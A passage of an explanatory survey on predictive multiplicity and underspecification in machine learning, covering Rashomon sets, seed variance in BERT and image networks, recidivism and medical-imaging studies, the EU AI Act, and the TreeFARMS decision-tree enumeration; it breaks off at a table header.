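Courts and banks often use a probability instead of a yes-or-no prediction. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, defined a person's *viable prediction range* as the span from the lowest to the highest probability that any near-optimal model gives them. They defined ambiguity as the share of people whose estimated risk can change by more than a chosen amount. In their tests on medical, lending and criminal justice data, every person's range was wider than zero.

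The results depended on whether "near-optimal" referred to the training loss, to how well a model ranked people by risk, or to how well its probabilities matched actual frequencies. In rearrest data, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. The sleep apnoea dataset had the most ambiguity but not the most discrepancy, so a low value on one measure does not guarantee a low value on the other.

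Hsu and Calmon's *Rashomon capacity*, from 2022, measures the conflict for a single person. Let *pᵢ* be the probabilities that model *i* gives to the possible outcomes, *wᵢ* a weight for that model, and *H* the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The weights add up to 1. The capacity for a person *x* is

$$m(x)=2^{C(x)},\qquad C(x)=\max_{w}\Big[H\Big(\sum_i w_i p_i\Big)-\sum_i w_i H(p_i)\Big].$$

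The bracket is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, so it is zero if all the models agree. The capacity ranges from 1, when all the models agree, to the number of possible outcomes, when for each outcome at least one model gives it probability 1.

If one model gives a person a 40% risk and another gives 60%, the capacity is 1.02. If the two risks are 10% and 90%, the capacity is 1.45. With a threshold of 50%, the models give opposite yes-or-no predictions in both cases, so the original ambiguity measure doesn't distinguish between them.

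### Medical scans and prison releases

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, studied five kinds of medical image, including X-rays and breast ultrasounds. For each kind, they trained 50 copies of each of four neural network designs, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. A prediction was unstable if the 50 copies disagreed on the diagnosis. The share of unstable predictions ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cell images to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

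Only two of these 1,000 networks were statistically distinguishable from the most accurate copy of the same design trained on the same kind of image. The others may not have been equally good, since a test on few images can miss large differences. For one design, the copies' accuracy on breast ultrasounds varied by up to 16%. But a hospital with only those images couldn't identify the best copy, and copies that did well on one set of held-out images often did worse on another.

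Lockfisch and colleagues then trained another 500 networks to compare a smaller design with one almost four times its size. On breast ultrasounds, the larger design raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of stable predictions by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, accuracy and the overall share of stable predictions hardly changed, but 5.2% of patients moved from stable to unstable predictions or the reverse. Upgrading a hospital's system could therefore change which patients receive an arbitrary diagnosis without changing its reported performance.

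Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a system that has helped prison staff in Catalonia assess inmates since 2009. It uses 43 facts about an inmate to predict whether they will return to prison for a new crime within five years. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,500 releases and searched for simple scoring rules with low error and similar error rates across groups. They required that no sign of rehabilitation raise the risk score.

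Their search with the smallest tolerance, one percentage point, produced 78 models. On 1,881 inmates released in 2019, two models chosen at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time, although they gave quite different weights to the facts. Singh and Castillo also proved a lower limit on how often the models agree. If *r* of *K* models are wrong about a person, *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person, and the models disagree most when their mistakes are spread evenly over everyone. By their formula, 78 models that are each wrong 30% of the time must agree at least 57% of the time. The models in the study agreed far more often because they mostly made mistakes about the same people.

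Singh and Castillo conclude that having many good models need not mean severe predictive multiplicity. But all 78 models agreed about only about 70% of inmates, so the choice of model could change the prediction for the other 30%. That is well within the range of 4% to 53% that Marx and colleagues reported. The result looks mild partly because average agreement between pairs of models gives little weight to a single dissenting model, while ambiguity counts every inmate on whom any model dissents. The searches also stopped before the solver could prove it had found the best models, so the 78 may omit competing models that disagree more.

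### Does an arbitrary decision wrong anyone?

Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that when many models are equally accurate, a developer can pick one that is also fairer, simpler or more robust. Multiplicity also weakens the usual justification for a decision. A bank can defend a rejection by pointing to its model's accuracy, but if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, accuracy doesn't explain why this applicant should be refused.

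Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrariness does not usually wrong the individual in itself. An employer who picks between similar candidates on a whim may be foolish, but the rejected candidate generally had no right to a better method. Creel and Hellman are concerned about arbitrariness on a large scale. Suppose each of three banks wrongly rejects 10% of reliable borrowers. If the banks' mistakes are independent, all three reject one reliable borrower in 1,000. If they use the same model, they all reject the same one in ten. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to decisions, which would make them no less arbitrary but would spread the burden.

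The two positions differ on what an institution owes an individual. Choosing among equally accurate models resembles setting an exam's pass mark in one way: a candidate who falls just short can't usually complain that 49 would have been as sensible as 50. But the pass mark is public, it applies to everyone in the same way, and candidates can prepare for it. Hardly any applicants know that rival models exist or which ones would have favoured them. An employer's freedom to choose is also a weaker argument for a prison service, which holds public power over people who can't apply elsewhere.

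The search for a *less discriminatory* model relies on the opportunity that Black and colleagues describe. Such a model is about as accurate as the current one but treats groups more equally. Some legal scholars argue that firms should look for one before deploying a model, because a firm can hardly defend unequal results as necessary for accuracy if an equally accurate model avoids them.

In the Catalan study, such a search brought only a modest benefit. Singh and Castillo had a solver minimise the largest difference in error rates between any two groups by age, sex and nationality, while keeping the overall error within one point of their best model. On the 2019 releases, the largest gap fell to about five points. Their models without this step already had an average gap of about six points in the share of missed reoffenders, so most of the advantage over more complex methods did not depend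 on the search. Adding a fairness criterion also doesn't always narrow the choice to a single model. When Marx and colleagues used equal accuracy across ethnic groups to break ties on the COMPAS rearrest data, 102 models were still within one point of the best on that criterion.

### Grounds for overturning a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, argue that conflicting predictions can give a person grounds to contest a decision. They distinguish contesting a decision, which means claiming it was wrong, from *recourse*, where the person accepts the decision and learns what to do differently, such as paying off a debt.

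For them, a decision is correct if it follows from applying the bank's own threshold to the true probability of repayment for people with the same recorded features. The bank doesn't know this probability, but it can only approve or reject. Suppose 30% of the good models approve an applicant and 70% reject them. Then 70% of the models are wrong if approval is correct, and 30% are wrong if rejection is correct. So the probability that a randomly selected model is wrong about this applicant is at least the smaller share, 30%.

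This argument depends on the bank having no good reason to prefer the model it chose. It also describes how a model is selected, not the particular refusal. An applicant whom 70% of models would reject and another whom only 30% would reject get the same limit of 30%, although the second has a stronger case. An applicant therefore needs to know whether most models would reject them, as well as how evenly the models split.

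The European Union's AI Act requires *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must also document accuracy "for specific persons" on whom they intend the system to be used. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose that providers meet this duty with a *conflict ratio*, the share of good models that give the minority prediction for a person. The ratio is 0 if the models are unanimous and 0.5 if they split evenly. The provider would give a tool for calculating it to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, which could then decide whether the system is reliable enough for that person.

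They suggest building the set of models simply by training many, varying the settings and the random seed, and giving each a different random resample of the data. In one test, they trained decision trees on artificial data in which half the cases had labels as random as a coin toss. When 10,000 trees all learned from the same sample, they agreed too often about these cases. With resampling, 200 trees came close to the correct conflict ratios. But the test used a tolerance of ten percentage points, compared with the one point that Marx and colleagues used, and a looser tolerance admits more conflict.

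A provider could counter the legal argument by saying that accuracy figures for each age group or sex are enough, because the Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues accept that the Act gives no criteria for choosing the persons, and that their proposal asks more of deployers than the law does. When they wrote, the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had since postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

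### A new name for uncertainty?

Statisticians have long studied how much predictions vary between plausible models. Bayesian methods, for example, assign a probability to every model in a class, which can be used to calculate the spread of predictions for each person. On this view, predictive multiplicity is a new name for ordinary uncertainty. The artificial data from Frohnapfel and colleagues support this, because the correct conflict ratio there only reflects which cases have random labels.

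Predictive multiplicity and uncertainty overlap, but they are not the same. Good models of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time are unsure of every toss, yet they all predict heads. But if half of the models give a loan applicant a 20% chance of repaying and half give 80%, the decision depends on which model the bank picked. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that models can also conflict when all their predictions lie close to the decision threshold, some just above and some just below. This kind of conflict mostly reflects uncertainty about the outcome, whereas a wide spread of predictions reflects uncertainty about the model.

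Ganesh and colleagues defend multiplicity as a separate term because it covers only models that meet the developer's selection criteria and could realistically have been deployed. The term presents arbitrariness as a result of the developer's choices, which the developer can record and reconsider. Marx and colleagues add that Bayesian methods usually end by combining the models into one, and that a sample of models may miss the ones that disagree most.

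This reply does more to justify asking a different question than measuring a different quantity. Older methods could also estimate much of the uncertainty that the new measures record, but the new measures draw attention to the people whose result depends on a choice the institution could have made differently.

### Ensembles and random choice

An institution can let many models vote instead of picking one, but much of the arbitrariness remains if the committee is small. If 55% of good models would approve an applicant, a random committee of five still rejects them 41% of the time, and a committee of 101 rejects them 16% of the time. For an applicant whom 90% would approve, a committee of five rejects less than 1% of the time. Voting therefore helps most when the models already largely agree. It also makes decisions harder to explain, which Singh and Castillo consider a serious drawback in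 prisons.

Choosing a model at random for each person follows Creel and Hellman's suggestion, but people tend to dislike it, and it can be less accurate than averaging the models.

Singh and Castillo instead give each inmate the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, following the principle of deciding in the defendant's favour when in doubt. Each score still comes from one simple model that staff can explain. The table shows their results for the inmates released in 2019.

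| Method | Accuracy | Flagged as high risk, of those who did not reoffend | Missed, of those who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Boosted trees | 63.6% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Single scoring model | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with a single scoring model, the policy wrongly flags about 200 fewer people and misses nearly 80 more reoffenders. Only 29% of these inmates reoffended, so almost any move towards leniency raises accuracy, and the policy's higher accuracy doesn't prove that the most lenient model is usually right. The training data also contained too many reoffenders, because nobody can confirm that a recently released person has stayed out of prison for five years. Raising the threshold of one model might bring some of the same gain.

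### Abstention and audits

A system can also pass a case to a person when its models disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues report that ensembles with this option gave more accurate and more stable diagnoses. But in each of their medical datasets, all copies of a network gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images, so checking for disagreement can't catch those errors.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, designed an audit that tries to catch more of these errors. They give each prediction a score that combines its *ensemble margin* and its *local variability*. The margin is how far the models' combined prediction lies from the decision threshold. The variability is how much each model's prediction changes when they slightly disturb its internal representation of the input. Predictions with low scores go to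 a human expert.

Such an audit can miss mistakes or send correct decisions to experts unnecessarily. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and sends 150 decisions to experts, including 60 of the mistakes. The *audit risk* is the 40 mistakes that nobody reviews, and the *audit cost* is the 90 correct decisions that experts review.

Banerjee and colleagues tested language models, some of them fine-tuned to classify rows of a table. Auditing an ensemble missed far fewer errors than auditing a single model and moderately increased the number of cases to review. Fairly small ensembles came close to the result for the whole distribution of good models, although they typically missed more errors and sent fewer correct predictions to experts. The evaluation assumes that the expert is always right, which is doubtful for predictions about reoffending. Singh and Castillo cite evidence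 that both experts and lay people overestimate that risk.

### Making the models agree

Another option is to change the models until they no longer conflict. Aaron Roth and colleagues proposed the underlying idea in 2023. If two models differ substantially about a large group of people, at least one of them must be wrong on average for that group, and a developer can use the group's actual outcomes to identify and correct it.

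Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, turned this into a practical method called *pairwise reconciliation*. It finds the two models that differ most and the cases where one predicts a clearly higher probability than the other. It then shifts the less accurate model's predictions on those cases, partly towards the true outcomes and partly towards the average prediction of all the models. For example, suppose the less accurate model predicts an average risk of 30% for a group whose true rate is 48%, and the average across all the models is 40%. With equal weight on both targets, its predictions rise by 14 points. The method accepts the change only if it reduces the error on held-out data, and then moves to the next pair.

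They combined this with two other steps. *Local patching* corrects a model whose predictions are consistently too high or too low for cases similar to the one at hand. *Outlier correction* changes the label of a training case if the models on average confidently predict the opposite. They tested the methods on four datasets with 25 good models each. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with averaging the models, and the last column gives how much less often pairs of models disagree.

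| Method | Income | COMPAS | Moving house | Travel time | Fall in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random model for each person | −0.95 | −3.29 | −1.17 | −4.16 | none |
| Best single model | +0.37 | +0.43 | −0.06 | +2.61 | none |
| Pairwise reconciliation | +0.28 | −0.73 | +0.99 | +2.58 | 91% to 99.8% |
| All three steps | +0.25 | −0.74 | +0.91 | +2.42 | 88% to 99% |

Reconciliation removed almost all the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. But the method moves the models towards each other by design, so their agreement afterwards is weak evidence that any one person's prediction is right. The method can use held-out outcomes to correct the average prediction for a group, but many different sets of individual predictions have the same average.

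Outlier correction is risky because it assumes that the record is wrong whenever the models confidently contradict it. Some low-risk people do reoffend, and their labels are accurate. Changing those labels trains the next set of models to repeat the old assumption with more confidence.

Haghighat and colleagues measure local accuracy as the average absolute difference between a prediction and the outcomes of similar cases, which rewards overconfidence. If 70% of similar people reoffended, a prediction of 0.7 matches that rate but scores 0.42, while a prediction of 1 gets a better (lower) score of 0.3. This probably explains why, on all four datasets, plain majority voting, which pushes predictions towards 0 or 1, improved this measure more than any of their methods did.

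Reconciliation also works against the remedy that Creel and Hellman prefer. If all lenders corrected their models until the models agreed, a borrower wrongly rejected by one lender would be rejected by all of them. Marx and colleagues recommend no single remedy. They suggest that institutions report conflicting predictions and let the people affected help decide what to do, and that in some cases an institution should give those people the favourable prediction or not deploy a model.

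## Neural networks retrained with a new random seed, from 2020

The exact searches that work for linear models are infeasible for a neural network with hundreds of millions of weights. Researchers instead retrain the network with many random seeds and compare the resulting models on kinds of input that the usual held-out test does not include.

### A hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers *fine-tune* it, meaning they continue its training on a particular task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a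 small classifier added on top.

Each of the 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 runs labeled 6,526 pairs correctly and another 526 incorrectly.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test of sentence pairs on which shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. This works well on MNLI, where the first sentence usually does imply the second if they share most of their words. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs, with a mean of 19%, while guessing would score 50%. On pairs with an extra phrase, such as "the judge behind the manager", it ranged from 4% to 76%. On passive sentences,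 no run scored above 4%.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many *local minima*, settings of the weights that no small change can improve, and that training is equally likely to end in any of them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and others that supports part of this. They checked which of the 100 networks they could join by a path through weight space without crossing high loss. This grouped the networks in almost the same way as whether they did well or badly on the word-overlap pairs. So the good networks lie in separate regions, as the good cut-offs for the six cards did after one label changed.

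### Stress tests

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in images, medicine and language. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out performance.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for *D* days, so early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*. Early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 1.2 with *D* = 1 and β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. The standard equations predict that 1.5% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. A program that fits the early data will return a pair near its starting point.

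D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the real task. In one set of skin images, doctors had drawn ink marks around spots they thought cancerous. Any model that predicts those data as well as possible must use the ink, so retraining would reproduce the fault every time. With underspecification, some runs have the fault and others don't. Their method looks for this variation:

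1. Train the same model several times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the seed.
2. Confirm that the runs do about equally well on ordinary held-out data.
3. Give every run a *stress test*, a set of inputs that checks a property the held-out data don't test.
4. Check whether the runs differ by more than chance would produce, and whether held-out performance predicts which of them do well.

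In one case, they trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, from scratch on the ImageNet photographs with 50 seeds. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on some 300 million images, and fine-tuned it 30 times. The stress tests included ImageNet photographs with artificial damage and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

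| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 runs was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on the standard test. The best run on the standard test was not reliably the best on damaged images. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 25% of standard photographs of the kinds of objects in ObjectNet, and to 51% of ObjectNet's own photographs. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since networks that are usually wrong can differ in more ways.

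The other case concerned gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which the grammar settles the answer but a stereotype about a profession might interfere. For each run, they measured the correlation between the effect of the pronoun's gender and the real share of women in each profession. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier comparison of different types of model had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. Runs fine-tuned from the same copy of BERT tended to have similar correlations, so some of the variation came from the seed used to train BERT from scratch.

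Label noise enlarges the Rashomon sets of small decision trees, but it doesn't explain the differences between networks retrained with new random seeds, because people can usually tell the right answer. D'Amour realised only after the project that Breiman had run a small version of the experiment with 100 networks in 2001.

Differences between seeds can also come from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences between runs by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another sentence task. For the smaller BERT, the standard deviation of test error between runs was 0.80 points, but an estimated 0.21 points with unlimited test cases. The runs were therefore nearly equal overall and mostly differed in which cases they got wrong. For the larger BERT the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so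 some runs really were worse. A small test set may therefore account for a few points' difference on a stress test, but not for a range from 0% to 66%.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

If a language model matched the true probabilities of its training text perfectly, every seed would produce the same predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how close real models come to this. A language model gives a probability *p*(*s*) to each possible next token *s*, which is a word or part of a word. For two models trained with different seeds, the difference between their predictions at one point in a text is

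$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_{s}p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}.$$

Fehlauer and colleagues compared models by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. They averaged it over pairs of models and over 4,662 tokens of text, using five seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

The models started out alike because they all gave nearly equal probability to every token. They became more alike between training steps 16 and 256, as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart sharply, as they began to use the preceding words. Their loss fell throughout, so they were fitting the data better even as they diverged. After that, the larger models slowly grew more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The models agreed well on common words such as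 "the", but their predictions of rare tokens ended further apart than at the start.

The trend with size suggests that seeds may matter less for larger models. But the text came from the same source as the training data, and the BERT runs also agreed well when tested that way. The results for BiT suggest caution, because more data and a larger network made it more accurate but did not remove the variation between runs. When the contrast changed, its runs differed more than ResNet-50's.

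Small networks still disagreed often in the 2026 experiments by Apicella and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, the accuracy of 100 networks had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. Yet at least two near-best networks gave different labels for up to about half of the photographs. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing images, they typically disagreed on less than 20% of the images. Changing every source of randomness at once gave results similar to those from changing only the starting weights.

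These experiments all used networks far smaller than the commercial language models of 2026. Training one of those models even five times to compare the copies would be extremely expensive. The effect is well established for networks of up to a few hundred million weights, but there is little evidence on how it changes in larger ones.

### Which solution a run reaches

A model with two weights shows how training selects one solution. A card's number is coded as +1 if large and −1 if small, its colour as +1 if red and −1 if blue, and its label as +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The output is *w*₁ × number + *w*₂ × colour, and a positive output means "yes". If number and colour match on every training card, the outputs equal the labels whenever *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1, so the solutions form a line. On a large blue card the output is *w*₁ − *w*₂.

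*Gradient descent*, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In this model each step changes both weights by the same amount, so *w*₁ − *w*₂ never changes. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3) and gives a large blue card a "yes". A run that starts at (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7) and gives it a "no". The starting weights determine these answers, and training doesn't change them.

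In this model, if we skip training, draw weights at random from the same bell-shaped distribution as the starting weights, and keep only those that fit the data, the weights we keep have exactly the same distribution as the trained ones. The *volume hypothesis* is that something similar holds for large networks, and that training is more likely to reach the kinds of solution that take up more of weight space.

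Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on yes-or-no tasks. They treated two networks as the same function *f* if they gave the same labels to a fixed set of test inputs. Let *P*(*f*) be the probability that random weights produce *f*, and *P*(*S*) the probability that random weights fit the training data *S*. If *f* fits the data, its probability among the random networks that fit is

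$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

Mingard and colleagues estimated the probability that training finds *f* by counting how often it did. They typically trained 10,000 to a million networks per experiment, stopping each at the first pass through the data with no mistakes. They couldn't sample enough random networks to estimate *P*(*f* | *S*) directly, so they used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

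The two probabilities were close for three types of network, on data that included film reviews and images of digits. Among functions that fit the training data, *P*(*f* | *S*) varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Training mostly found the few likely functions, which were simple and made few errors. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the design of the network, more than the training method, explains why large networks do well on new cases. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), reports similar agreement for two training methods on small logical functions, and some signs that training sometimes departs from random sampling.

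If this holds generally, a committee of trained networks is closer to the random draws that query by committee requires than it seemed from the small card program. But "the same function" here means the same labels on inputs like the training data. Two networks that would differ on a blue 9 count as identical if the test set has no such card, so the result doesn't show that the volume hypothesis predicts behaviour on a stress test.

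### Sampling without training

In *guess-and-check* experiments, researchers draw random weights and keep the networks that fit the training data, without using gradient descent. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) explains how this estimates *P*(*S*), the probability that a random network fits the training set: if *M* draws yield *N* networks that fit, the estimate is *N*/*M*. A function that assigned yes-or-no labels at random would fit *n* examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and about one in 10¹⁵ for 50. Random networks do better if they favour functions like the true one, but direct sampling soon becomes impractical as the dataset grows. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), by Scherlis and Belrose, addresses the corresponding problem for a network that training has already produced,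 whose probability is far too small to estimate by counting random draws.

In 2023 Chiang and colleagues found that random networks that fit the training data also did well on new data. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the network's design, because random weights in an ordinary network usually produce a simple function. The result disappeared when the experimenters used a network designed not to favor simple functions. The paper also notes that bad solutions with low loss exist, but random sampling is unlikely to find them.

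Other experiments seemed to contradict this, since random networks that fit the data did poorly on new cases. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the conflicting studies had used training sets of very different sizes. For binary networks and training sets of intermediate size, they estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient learning generally had an advantage over random sampling, which shrank as the training data grew. So the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, adds a bias of its own, which matters most when data are scarce.

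Mingard and colleagues also found small but measurable differences between optimisers. A variation on the card example shows how such differences can arise. The number is now coded as +2 or −2, and three other features, such as colour, border and typeface, are each coded as +1 or −1 and always have the same sign as the number in training. If all weights start at zero, gradient descent gives the number four sevenths of the output and the other features three sevenths. An optimiser that moves every weight by about the same amount at each step, as Adam does early in training, gives the number two fifths and the other features three fifths. Both fit the training cards perfectly, but on a card with a large number and the other features reversed, gradient descent gives "yes" and the equal-step optimiser gives "no".

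Training can depart much further from volume than this. In the small card program, for example, most runs end at the edges of the fitting range.

### What a sample of seeds can show

If two runs behave differently on a stress test, this is enough to prove the data and the training procedure didn't determine that behaviour. Experimenters have used the same approach to find out which goals trained agents acquire.

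Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence than disagreement. All 100 BERT runs failed on passive sentences, but another network that fits MNLI might not. The runs shared their architecture, training data and initial BERT weights, and any of these could have caused the failure. McCoy and colleagues expected more variation if they had retrained BERT itself each time, and the five copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained from scratch support that. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as a conservative indicator of what the training procedure leaves open. Retraining can miss much of the variation even in simple models. For example, Marx and colleagues found far more conflicting predictions with an exact search than in a batch of trained models.

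A sample can also be too small to include rare outcomes. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment by Liška and others in which only a few of 5,000 networks could combine simple rules in new ways. If one run in 200 succeeds, 100 runs have a 61% chance of including no successes. If none of 100 runs shows some behaviour, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of runs would show it. That limit applies to training runs, not to the share of all good models that behave that way.

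Apicella and colleagues checked how many runs they needed to estimate the share of networks within the tolerance. With 10 networks, the estimate typically differed by 14 percentage points from the figure for their full pool of 100, and with 50 networks by three points. The full pool is itself a sample, so this doesn't show that 100 is enough for other networks or other measures. Training with more seeds also doesn't reveal disagreement on inputs that nobody thinks to test, such as a blue 9.

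### Different explanations for the same output

The two-weight model also shows why the same network output can have more than one explanation. The solutions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) give identical outputs on every training card, but the number supplies 70% of the output in the first and 30% in the second, so a correct description of one can be wrong about the other.

Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained models to predict what a car would do in real traffic from the positions and movements of objects around it. They kept 100 tree-based models, within 2% of each other in performance, and the best 32 of 116 neural networks. They used SHAP to rank the features behind each prediction, and the rankings differed substantially within each type of model and between the two. They suggest that the ambiguity comes from the problem itself and not only from how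 they built the models. They also cite an experiment by Müller and others, who trained networks from different starting weights to give exactly the same outputs on a dataset and still found significant disagreement between the explanations.

Some of the disagreement may come from the explanation methods, which can give different results even for a single model. Apicella and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing networks with one method at a time, and only on inputs where both networks gave the same label. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer of their most important features than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. The difference was smaller on images. They caution that such methods show which inputs are associated with a prediction, not how the network computes it.

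## Listing every good decision tree, from 2022

Retraining a network with new seeds gives a sample of the set of good models, but nobody knows how much of that set it misses. For small decision trees, a program can list the whole set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presented TreeFARMS, the first program to do this. The earlier experiments on noisy labels and on HIV genes depended on such lists.

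The difficulty is the number of candidates. A tree over *p* yes-or-no features with at most *d* questions in a row is either a single leaf or one of *p* questions followed by two smaller trees over the remaining features. The number of trees is therefore

$$N(d,p)=1+p\,N(d-1,p-1)^2,\qquad N(0,p)=1.$$

With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ decision trees that ask at most four questions along any path, not counting the different ways to label the leaves. A computer that checked a billion trees a second would need more than 260 years to check them all.

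### A price for every leaf

TreeFARMS scores a tree by its error rate plus a fixed charge for each leaf. If a tree *t* has *k*(*t*) leaves and makes *m*(*t*) mistakes on *n* training cases, its score is

$$\mathrm{Obj}(t)=\frac{m(t)}{n}+\lambda\,k(t),$$

where λ (lambda) is the *penalty*. The program lists every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score. The tolerance here is a percentage of the best score, whereas earlier examples used a fixed number of percentage points.

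Suppose the best tree for 1,000 loan applicants has four leaves and makes 200 mistakes, and the penalty is 0.01 per leaf. Its score is 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24, so a tolerance of 10% sets the limit at 0.264. A tree with six leaves and 198 mistakes scores 0.258 and is listed. A tree with seven leaves and 200 mistakes scores 0.27 and is left out because of its size, although it is as accurate as the best tree.

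### Discarding trees before they are complete

TreeFARMS builds on GOSDT, an earlier program that finds the single best tree. It runs GOSDT once to learn the best score, then searches again with a fixed score limit. The second search turns off two of GOSDT's shortcuts, which are safe for finding the best tree but could discard near-optimal ones.

The search works with partial trees, in which some leaves are final and others may still split. Further splits can't undo the mistakes in the final leaves, and they can only add leaves. The final leaves' mistakes plus the penalty for the current leaves therefore give a lower bound on the score of every tree that can grow from the partial one. Suppose a partial tree for the loan data has five leaves, and its final leaves make 220 mistakes. The bound is 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27, which is above the limit of 0.264, so the program discards the partial tree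 and everything that could grow from it, which may be billions of trees.

Applicants with identical recorded features but different repayment outcomes tighten the bound, because every tree misclassifies at least one of them. If the final leaves make only 180 mistakes, but identical records make at least 40 more unavoidable among the other applicants, the bound is again 0.27. A tree with a bound of 0.26 may itself qualify, but the program doesn't extend it because any further split would add at least 0.01.

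### Reusing work and storing the result

Many trees contain the same subproblem. For example, asking "over 30?" and then "owns a home?" selects the same applicants as asking in the opposite order. TreeFARMS identifies each subproblem by the cases it contains, so it finds the good subtrees for a group of applicants once and reuses them wherever that group comes up.

The program also stores subtrees in groups instead of writing out whole trees. Mistakes come in whole numbers, so there are far fewer possible scores than trees, and many subtrees share a score. In an example from Xin and colleagues, the first question splits ten cases in half. The left half has five possible subtrees with three different scores (0.30, 0.20 and 0.10), and the right half has three subtrees with two scores (0.20 and 0.10). There are 15 combinations, but the program adds only six pairs of scores. With a limit of 0.40,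 it rejects only the pair that adds up to 0.50, so 14 trees remain. Version space algebra saves memory in the same way.

Each group also stores the number of trees it contains, so the program can draw a random tree from the set even when the set is too large to write out.

### How many good trees there are

Xin and colleagues ran TreeFARMS on ten datasets. The Rashomon set sizes in this table come from multiplying their run times by the number of trees found per second. The tolerance was 10% of the best score (15% for the voting records), and the penalty was 0.01 (0.005 for the car data).

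| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | Run time | Trees in the set |
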